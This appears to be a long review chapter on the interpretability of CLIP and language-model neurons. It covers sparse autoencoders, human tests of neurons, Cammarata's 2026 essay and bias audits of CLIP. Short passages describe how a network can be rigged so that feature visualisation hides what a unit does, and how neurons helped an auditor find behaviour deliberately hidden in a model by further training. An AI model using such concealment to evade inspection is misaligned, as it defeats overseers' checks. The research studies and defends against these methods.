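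### Building sparsity into CLIP

Both methods describe a model after training, but in Sparse CLIP, Qin and colleagues trained the model itself to produce sparse output. They enlarged CLIP's output from 768 to 55,296 numbers and applied ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. CLIP compares this sparse vector directly with captions, so there is no decoder and no reconstruction error. In small trials, ReLU without the larger output made the model worse, and so did adding a top-k rule or a sparsity penalty, probably because these forced the output to become sparse too early in training. Lowering the ceiling on CLIP's scale factor made the output sparser, though the team can't fully explain why.

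The researchers then trained ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The table compares an ordinary model with two sparse versions, in which about 0.7% and 0.5% of the features are active. The last two rows give the percentage of cases where the correct match came first.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general sets, average accuracy | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
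| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Six fine-grained sets, average accuracy | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the picture for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for a picture | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. This is roughly right for classification, although the gain in the first row comes mostly from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Retrieval is clearly worse, and it worsens as sparsity increases. They suspect that the sparse models mainly capture the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several. The larger output also gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, so the models differ in more than sparsity.

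Sparse CLIP's features respond to text as well as pictures, so a researcher can name them by finding the words that activate them most. One feature responds to British currency, buildings and food, and to the names of British cities. In SAEs trained on an existing CLIP model's image and text vectors, most features had responded to only pictures or only text. The researchers could also follow how Sparse CLIP's features changed during training. One responded most to "goatee" at first, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

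To compare interpretability, the team measured the similarity between pictures that activate the same feature. The average similarity was 0.559 for the sparser model and 0.519 for a published SAE, against 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The SAE came from the smaller ViT-B/32, so some of the difference may be due to the underlying model. The main limitation is that these results describe newly trained models, not the ordinary CLIP encoders already in use.

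### Features that span layers or the whole picture

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not how the network computes them. A transcoder learns to imitate a computation instead: it takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through a sparse code. The substitute for CLIP's MLPs that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained is a cross-layer transcoder. With zᵢ as the code of layer i and Wᵢⱼ as a learned matrix, its prediction for layer j is

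ŷⱼ = Σᵢ≤ⱼ zᵢ Wᵢⱼ

The prediction is a sum, so each earlier layer's contribution can be calculated directly. For image patches, most of the contribution came from the layer being predicted, while for the class token it came from many layers.

The MLP substitutes were least accurate in the middle and later layers of ViT-B/32, around layers 7 to 9, where they captured about 86% of the variance. These layers overlap with those whose neurons mattered most in Gandelsman and colleagues' tests. Errors also accumulate when several MLPs in a row are replaced. The substitutes preserved accuracy best when they replaced only later layers or only the class token's computations, so explanations based on them are most reliable for those parts of the network.

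A different problem is that a label such as "dog" doesn't say how much of the picture a feature depends on. The feature might respond to a whole animal or just to a patch of fur. The Contextual Dependency Score of Ro and colleagues separates these cases with the shifted crops that they also used to study outlier tokens. For each of the five pictures that activate a feature most, they compare the feature's activation maps over the area that both crops share:

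score = average of EMD(M₁, M₂) / ((p − 1)√2)

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance that activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, and p is the number of patches along one side. In ViT-B/16, p is 14. Suppose a feature in this model is active on a single patch, and its activation moves three patches across and four down in the second crop. The EMD is then 5, and the score is 5 / 18.4 = 0.27. A feature that stays on the same fur scores close to 0.

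In three CLIP models, most features had low scores, but some formed separate peaks at high scores. Ro and colleagues removed the low-scoring and high-scoring features in turn and trained simple classifiers on what remained. They concluded that low-scoring features carry fine spatial detail, while high-scoring ones carry information about the whole scene. A heatmap of a high-scoring feature could therefore be misleading, because the highlighted patch may not contain the evidence that activated the feature.

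### Objections to learned features

Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from its explanation. When Qin and colleagues replaced the activations of ViT-B/32 with a published SAE's reconstruction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. This loss of about one point could be concentrated in a few rare categories. The error is at least measurable, and SAEs like Zaigrajew and colleagues' make it very small, but they use more active features per picture than anyone will inspect. Qin and colleagues also cite research on language models in which SAE features had no consistent overall advantage over the raw activations for detecting properties of a text.

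A second objection is that the features may depend on the SAE as much as on the model. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, just as "park" could replace "dog" and "grass" in the earlier example, so two training runs may find different features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies that found SAE features unstable or fragile. Joseph and colleagues' results show how much the choice of SAE can matter in CLIP. With three differently trained SAEs for the same layer, the looser rule gave worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 36.6%, 25.6% and 22.4%, the last being no improvement.

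Comparisons with random baselines give mixed results. Joseph and colleagues also switched off random features, which almost never changed worst-group accuracy. This supports their selection, but most features are inactive on any given image, so removing a random one would usually do nothing. Features that are just as active but unrelated to the cue would be a stricter control. In the SpLiCE study, real words clearly outperformed random directions on accuracy but often not on reconstruction, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary is meaningful.

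Chiaburu and colleagues also tested whether the usual quality measures agree with each other. They trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three datasets, giving 27 combinations. The models were DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer, and SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP. To score a feature, they divided pictures into 16 squares and had one model describe each square. A language model then guessed from these descriptions what the feature responds to, and used that guess to predict the feature's activations on other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

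The SAEs reconstructed 89 to 99% of the variance, but their average prediction scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Most measures had little relation to one another, so an SAE can score well on one and poorly on another. The prediction score did not correlate with the MonoSemanticity score, even though both are meant to measure interpretability.

This is a fair warning against relying on any single score, but the low values are weaker evidence about SAEs in general. In one type of SAE, half of all features were active at a time, so it was hardly sparse. The written descriptions also lose visual detail, and the researchers acknowledge that a low score may be due to the captions. When they shuffled the captions, the score dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so it does measure something. In a small comparison with human judgment, 16 people rated two features, and their scores on 14 usable pictures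 correlated with the model's at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

### Checking a claim with features or neurons

Suppose someone outside a company has to check its claim that its image model ignores written text. A neuron is part of the model, so anyone with the weights can look up the same neuron and get the same activations. To look up an SAE feature, the checker also needs the SAE, and needs to know which layer and pictures it was trained on. But an SAE offers tens of thousands of additional candidates to test, some of them more specific than any neuron. If switching off a group of text features stops the model from misidentifying objects with written labels on them, the company's claim is false, even if another SAE would have divided text into different features.

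Failing to find a text feature would be much weaker evidence. The SAE's training pictures may have contained little writing, its features may mix text with something else, or the information may be in the part it doesn't reconstruct. Neurons can't prove absence either, as the search for a San Francisco neuron showed, but their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output. With an SAE, the checker can at least test whether the missing part matters by running the model on the reconstructed activations. If the model still misreads labels, the SAE has captured at least part of the cause. If the misreadings stop, the SAE has lost something essential and can't support the company's claim.

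It is also still unclear whether sparse autoencoder features are easier to understand than CLIP's MLP neurons. Pach et al. and Joseph et al. compared the features with coordinates of the residual stream or the image vector, which are a weaker baseline than MLP neurons.

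## Whether single neurons can be understood: human tests and the 2026 reappraisal

A label such as "snow" or "yacht" predicts how a neuron will respond to pictures nobody has tried yet. Researchers have mostly judged such labels themselves, as Goh and colleagues did with their sample of 50 neurons. A stricter test is to give the label to someone else and see whether it helps them predict the neuron's responses correctly.

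### Asking people to predict activations

Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel ran this test in their 2023 paper *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They examined 767 units from nine vision models, or about 85 per model. Participants saw one set of images that activated a unit strongly and another that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new photographs would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses.

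The models included GoogLeNet, from 2014, and two versions of CLIP, one a ResNet and the other a vision transformer. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some were harder. Larger models were no easier to interpret than smaller ones, and more training data did not help.

This is consistent with the 2021 catalogue, which mostly covers one late layer of one CLIP model. A model can contain a striking Spider-Man neuron even if its typical unit is no more predictable than GoogLeNet's.

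The test also doesn't measure whether a neuron has a single meaning. If a neuron's examples show yachts and cabriolets, anyone choosing between a yacht and a loaf of bread will pick the yacht, so a polysemantic neuron can get a perfect score. A neuron that responds to one subtle texture might score close to 50% because people overlook the texture. And since the two photographs come from opposite ends of the neuron's range, a high score is little evidence that people understand its medium activations. Participants could do well on CLIP's East Africa neuron by looking for flags, without learning that its more common, medium activations mostly relate to people's appearance.

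### Feature visualisations that mislead

Participants in the 2023 study did better with photographs as examples than with feature visualisations. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, from the same year, Robert Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues questioned whether these optimised images are reliable. They modified a network so that a unit responded normally to photographs but its feature visualisation showed a picture they had chosen.

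The trick works because optimised images look so different from photographs that a small added circuit can tell them apart. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the unit's usual activation. Otherwise it passes on a response tuned to the chosen picture. The optimiser starts from noise, so it receives only the second response and moves towards that picture. A developer could use this to hide what a unit does from anyone who relies on feature visualisation.

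Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. Photographs of the same category tend to activate similar units in a classifier, but images optimised for that category activated rather different units through much of the network. An optimised image can therefore produce a high activation through different units than photographs do. The researchers also proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very limited class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

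Most entries in the 2021 catalogue don't depend on optimised images alone, because Goh and colleagues also looked at photographs and printed words. But the doubt affects one famous neuron, which responds to cats and cars.

Other methods can mislead too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotions. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where several methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, gave plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights.

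Neuron labels carry the same risk. Among thousands of neurons, some will by chance have top pictures that seem to share a theme. A good label is better evidence if the same procedure finds fewer good labels in an untrained network, or for random directions in the trained one. Goh and colleagues had the impression that CLIP's neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but they gave no measurement.

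### Conjoined neurons

Goh and colleagues noticed that the polysemantic neurons in CLIP often respond to things with a suspicious link. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which all begin with "Phil". Another responds to actors and velociraptors, and the singular of both words ends in "tor".

They called such neurons "conjoined". They suggested that two subjects overlap superficially in one facet, such as spelling, and that the neuron then extends from this overlap in several directions. They offered three possible reasons. The overlap might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet distinguish the two words. The words might still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, such as those with very large print. Or combining them might save space, as in superposition. The researchers also could not rule out coincidence, because neurons with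 so many facets are likely to overlap somewhere.

Goh and colleagues contrasted these neurons with one in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) that responds to both cats' heads and cars. They concluded that it detects two separate things, because feature visualisation produced a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. They therefore rejected the explanation that it detects a single shared feature, such as a resemblance between cats' eyes and headlights.

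### A co-author changes his mind

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2021 catalogue, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. In October 2026 he published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that rejects the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons. He argues that the best-known examples misled the field, himself included, and that researchers can study neurons directly after all. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

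The cat-and-car neuron is one of his examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The optimised images from 2021 count against a neuron that detects only a V, but not against one that began with a V and later came to respond to whole cats' heads and whole cars. Showing the network plain V shapes would test the first possibility, and following the neuron through training would test the second.

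Cammarata calls this kind of growth "recursive generalization" and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. In one of his examples, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two patterns that seem unrelated. He traces the idea to a forgotten subsection of the 2021 paper, evidently the one about conjoined neurons. At that time he had not watched neurons develop during training.

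The difference matters because superposition would make a neuron's combination of meanings nearly arbitrary. If a network can combine cars with dogs, cats or violins about equally well, knowing one of a neuron's meanings doesn't help anyone guess the others. It does offer a clue if neurons expand from one concept to related ones.

### The evidence from vision models

Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He finds 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version easy to interpret.

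He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share one, the smallest versions should instead have had the strangest mixtures.

This challenges the toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built. Their artificial features were unrelated by design, so the small network had nothing sensible to merge and could only drop features or overlap them. Real pictures contain many related things, so a network short of neurons can merge hatchbacks and saloons into one feature with little loss. The toy models show that superposition can happen, but the size experiment suggests that merging related features may be a better option for a vision model.

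Cammarata also disputes the main example of superposition in a real network. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he never saw another circuit like it. If he is right, the standard account of superposition in InceptionV1 rested on a single example that lacked the most important step, the recovery of the feature.

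The figure of 99 to 100% needs more support, because it depends on what Cammarata considers easy to interpret, and he was testing his own hypothesis. Also, unlike CLIP, an ImageNet classifier has a last layer that feeds directly into scores for 1,000 named categories, which may encourage its neurons to match things people have names for.

His result also seems at odds with the human tests, where none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, the network whose last layer he found hard to read. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Zimmermann and colleagues tested units from several depths and compared models that differed in many respects at once, whereas Cammarata changed only the architecture. Their participants also saw only a few images per unit. Running the human test on both of his versions of InceptionV1 would show whether other people notice the improvement.

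Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of counterevidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of the original network and found curve detectors that fill gaps left by the known curve neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Cammarata's explanation concerns later layers, so it doesn't obviously account for polysemantic neurons in these early ones.

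The additional curve detectors are less of a problem for him. If one neuron responds to curves at 0 degrees and another to curves at 45 degrees, a curve at 22 degrees might activate both a little. An autoencoder with room for more features can give that angle its own feature, even though the two neurons already represented it in an understandable way.

### The evidence from language models

Earlier studies had found neurons in language models very hard to interpret. Cammarata cites a 2023 study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

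For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons in many current language models compute two weighted sums, pass one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiply the result by the other. If the sums are 3 and −2, SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86, and the activation is about −5.7. Activations can therefore be strongly negative, and negative values can have their own meaning. The distinction between poles hardly matters in CLIP's vision transformers, because they use GELU, which never returns less than about −0.17.

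Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and on what he considers "one thing". One neuron in a language model responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 passages activate this neuron, of which the 10 strongest are about the *Titanic*, the next 30 are about other voyages, and the last 60 are about steam engines. A researcher who looks only at the top 10 will conclude that the neuron responds to one thing. Someone who reads all 100 might count three things, or might group them all as "travel in the age of steam" and count one.

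Some of the extra functions that neurons appear to have are artifacts of the tools used to study them. The *Titanic* neuron also activated on text that seemed unrelated to ships. The tool had analyzed only the words before each activation, so it missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

The following month, a companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

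Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components had activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one dominant mode. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words end in the same three letters, but Colorado also has tornadoes, so the link could just as easily come from meaning as from spelling.

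AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers checked in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations. It repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair.
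- Agents wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else, so even a vague description such as "geography" would pick out many of the passages that activate a Colorado neuron. The second is more demanding because it requires the right activation on each token and measures the effect on the model, though only where the neuron is strongly active. The third shows that a description helps find inputs that strongly activate the neuron, but a description could pass while covering only one of a neuron's two meanings.

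### What a neuron writes

A neuron that responds to different things may still serve one purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons contribute to the output. Dunlap works at Anthropic, and Shone did this work through its Fellows Program. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

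One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, and an existing automatic description of when it activates doesn't include the name.

"John" could count as one concept or two. It is a single word, and a language model has to produce words, but here it refers to both a program and an evangelist. A study of what the neuron refers to in the world might count two meanings, so the 1% applies to the neuron's output and cannot be compared directly with the 18% of neurons that were polysemantic in the 2021 sample.

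Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

Shone and Dunlap's second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether such knowledge is useful. They chose neurons by their descriptions, the text that activates them and what they output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately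 hidden in a model by further training.

This is a sensible way to judge neurons because it doesn't depend on how many meanings anyone assigns to them. A trained classifier is better for a known harm with plenty of examples, but neurons are more useful when there are no labelled examples or the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

### How much anyone would have to read

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons act together.

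The first large check of Goodfire's numbers supports this concern. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons per token, though these were a smaller share of their total.

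| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 → 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 → 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 → 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 → 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so a complete explanation of one token in the largest model could involve 286,000 neurons. Explaining one particular answer may take far fewer. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that small circuits of neurons can describe a model's behaviour faithfully.

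Goodfire's figure of 92.2% also leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly text about cooking, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in cooking. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They had not tested the 90% estimate either, so their results cover how many neurons are active but don't establish what those neurons mean.

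A description may also fit only the kind of text that produced it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), posted under the name testingthewaters, suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because models are most likely to behave unexpectedly on such inputs. It also proposes that, at minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

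CLIP's history supports this advice. Someone who had only seen neuron 1330 respond to photographs of piggy banks would not have foreseen the attack with printed dollar signs.

### Neurons for pictures and words in other models

CLIP learns from pictures and captions together, so it is not very surprising that some of its neurons connect the two. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found such neurons in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They used an existing system that combined GPT-J with BEIT, an image encoder trained without text. Only the linear map between the two models had been trained on captioned pictures. It turned BEIT's output into 196 vectors that GPT-J could process like words.

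To test whether the linear map translated the picture into words by itself, the researchers looked up the words closest to each of its output vectors. These words scored 19.17 on a measure of how well text fits an image, no better than the 19.22 for words chosen for random vectors. The translation therefore seemed to happen inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons responsible, they scored each neuron k for a word c in the caption:

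score = Zₖ × ∂y_c / ∂Zₖ

Here Zₖ is the neuron's value before its activation function on the last image vector, and y_c is the model's score for the word. The second factor, the gradient, measures how much a small increase in Zₖ would raise that score. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. A neuron that the picture activates more strongly, with a value of 5, still scores zero if its gradient is zero.

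They then identified which words each high-scoring neuron makes more likely. A neuron in layer 14 responds to the parts of pictures that show horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons had mostly proper English words in their top ten, and the researchers called only these interpretable. On a measure of how well text fits the image, the words from these neurons scored 23.43, almost as high as GPT-J's full captions at 23.62. Words from neurons belonging to other pictures scored 21.74.

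Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the caption's word by 80% on average. Switching off an equal number of random neurons in the same layers had hardly any effect. The selected neurons therefore matter, but the selection had already favoured neurons that should raise the probability of that word. The test doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, and because it switched off thousands at once, it can't show what any one of them contributes.

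GPT-J's neurons also do a different job from CLIP's. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron is in an image encoder and responds to photographs, drawings and printed words alike. GPT-J's horse neuron takes information that an encoder has already extracted and makes the language model more likely to produce related words. Schwettmann and colleagues studied only this one combination of models, and asked whether similar neurons would appear if a model received raw pixels instead. Researchers can now investigate this. Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* describes a model that has no separate vision encoder and handles pictures and text in a single transformer. Any neurons in it that connect a thing with its name must therefore be in the same network that writes the answers.

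### What this means for CLIP

The new experiments of 2026 used InceptionV1 and language models. CLIP provided the first hint of the theory, but the main results have not been reproduced on it. CLIP's neurons may well follow the same pattern, since its conjoined neurons fit the theory neatly. But those neurons link concepts by spelling, which is unusually easy to recognise, and the remaining polysemantic neurons are harder to judge.

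Neuron 2914 of ViT-B/32 is a good test case because its descriptions mix yachts, cabriolets, pinstriped suits and a Bullmastiff's neck folds. A supporter of Cammarata's view might say that the neuron began with expensive vehicles and grew to include other signs of wealth. That doesn't explain the Bullmastiff, though the algorithm that chose the descriptions may have added it only to improve the numerical fit.

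An inventive person can find a link between almost any two things. Cats and cars, for example, could be linked by a V shape, by shiny round eyes and headlights, or by sitting in driveways. Researchers could guard against this by pairing subjects that activate the same polysemantic neuron, mixing in pairs drawn from different neurons, and asking people who don't know which is which to rate how closely each pair is related. If the same-neuron pairs were rated no more closely related than the others, the links would mean very little.

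Even a sensible mixture can cause mistakes. The Llama neuron does no harm by promoting "John" in two contexts if "John" is the right word in both. But a CLIP neuron that responds to both yachts and cabriolets can make the model confuse them, and Gandelsman and colleagues used this kind of side effect to design misleading pictures. Knowing how the mixture arose might help predict these errors but would not prevent them.

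Much of Goodfire's approach should be practical for CLIP. ViT-B/32 has 36,864 neurons in its image encoder, few enough for AI agents to describe them all and for people to check a large sample. Testing how the neurons developed would also require copies of the model saved during training. The closest observation so far comes from Qin and colleagues, who followed a Sparse CLIP feature from "goatee" to Ryan Gosling and David Beckham. Each concept is related to the one before it, as Cammarata would expect. However, Qin and colleagues tracked only what activated the feature most, so it is unclear whether the feature kept responding to goatees as it took on new concepts or stopped responding to them.

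## Neurons for race, religion and gender, and attempts to correct bias

Some neurons in CLIP link groups of people with things that demean them. OpenAI named three in the RN50x4 model when it announced the 2021 study. Neuron 1895 responds to the Middle East and is associated with terrorism, and neuron 395 responds to immigration and Latin America. Neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which reminded OpenAI of photo-tagging incidents with earlier models.

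### Associations in the 2021 study

Goh and colleagues give more detail about the link with terrorism. One neuron, apparently the same one, responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". A single neuron might combine two subjects by coincidence, so the team also compared words using many activations at once. They ran a picture of each word through the network and subtracted the average activations for 10,000 English words. The resulting vector for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest value they saw for any word that doesn't contain "terror".

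The subtraction matters because all these pictures show black text on a white background. Suppose the average word has the vector (10, 0, 0) and two unrelated words have (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" scored about 0.98, which is very little evidence that CLIP associates them.

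The sums for emotion words also include sensitive neurons. The sum for "accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. A neuron for mental illness contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". If the sum for "confident" is right, a photograph of an overweight person should match that word slightly better than an otherwise identical one of a thin person. The team's check on a blank image covered only the top neuron in each sum, so it did not test all of these links.

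### When an association becomes a bias

A neuron for a sensitive subject doesn't prove that CLIP treats anyone unfairly. Goh and colleagues suggest that a "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. They still consider such neurons a warning sign. They also hope neurons will draw attention to biases few people look for, such as different treatment of parents when a child's drawing is in the background.

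Two further tests could establish whether neuron 1895 does harm. To measure biased behaviour, a researcher could take pairs of photographs that differ only in a sign of religion, such as a headscarf, and compare how well each matches captions about terrorism. If the headscarf raises the match, the researcher could measure the neuron's part in this by holding it at its average activation and checking whether the difference shrinks more than it does when other, equally active neurons are held at theirs. Goh and colleagues reported neither test for this neuron.

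### Audits of CLIP's answers

An audit can also count CLIP's answers without examining its neurons. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes such a test on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a face dataset designed to balance race, gender and age. CLIP could choose from 14 labels that combined seven racial categories with two genders. The team added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table gives the percentage of pictures in each category that received one of the added labels.

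| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Overall, CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures a non-human label. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

CLIP gave crime labels to White people most often, perhaps partly because it picks whichever label best matches an image. In a separate test of racial categories, it classified only 58.3% of White faces as White, compared with 91.3% accuracy for the other categories together. Web captions probably seldom mention that someone is white, so the label "White" may match these faces weakly, making CLIP more likely to pick "criminal" instead.

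The available labels had an even clearer effect on children. CLIP gave 35.0% of those aged three to nine a crime or non-human label, but only 4.3% once the team added the label "child". For people in their twenties, the share fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. As with the apple and the iPod, some of the errors occurred because CLIP had no suitable label to choose. This explains less of the high rate of non-human labels for Black people, because the options already included labels for them.

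An ordinary accuracy test would have missed all this. CLIP identified gender correctly for more than 95% of the faces in every racial category.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) presents the same experiments, so it does not independently confirm the results. It describes another test, on photographs of members of the US Congress, in which CLIP could assign several labels to each picture. When the team accepted any label with a probability above 4%, the leading occupations for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. So a developer who chose the lower threshold would expose users to stereotypes that the higher one hides.

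### What each approach misses

The FairFace audit could not have found the link between "confident" and being overweight, because FairFace has no labels for weight and the test included no emotions. The audit also didn't offer "terrorist" or "immigrant" as an answer. An audit covers only the groups and answers that someone thought to include, while searching through neurons can suggest new ones.

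Inspecting CLIP's neurons doesn't show how often the model will make an offensive mistake. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the label "child" or of the 0.5% threshold from the neurons, because both effects depend on how a developer sets up the classifier. A list of troubling neurons can also suggest the wrong priorities. Middle Eastern faces ranked third for crime labels, although someone who had seen only neuron 1895 might have expected them to rank first.

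Both approaches found that CLIP models associate Black people with apes. Neuron 1257 did not cause the 14.4% in the table, because the neuron is in RN50x4 and the audit used ViT-L/14. The two findings suggest that different CLIP models learned a similar association. To connect a neuron with an error rate, researchers would have to run the audit on the model that contains the neuron, with and without it.

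### Correcting gender bias through attention heads

The method Yeo and colleagues used on Waterbirds also works on gender bias. It switches off the heads that push towards wrong answers and strengthens the useful ones. They tested it on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested whether the correction carried over to the other 152.

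The table shows the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and women, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the average for the ten occupations with the largest gaps in the original model, and the second is the average for all occupations. The third column shows the effect of switching off heads that people chose based on their TEXTSPAN descriptions. The last column comes from an earlier method that adjusts the caption vectors rather than the heads.

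| Model | Original | Heads chosen by hand | Yeo and colleagues | Adjusted captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.0 / 16.3 | 42.2 / 11.0 | 10.0 / 9.4 | 36.2 / 10.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 42.7 / 10.2 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 29.7 / 9.2 |
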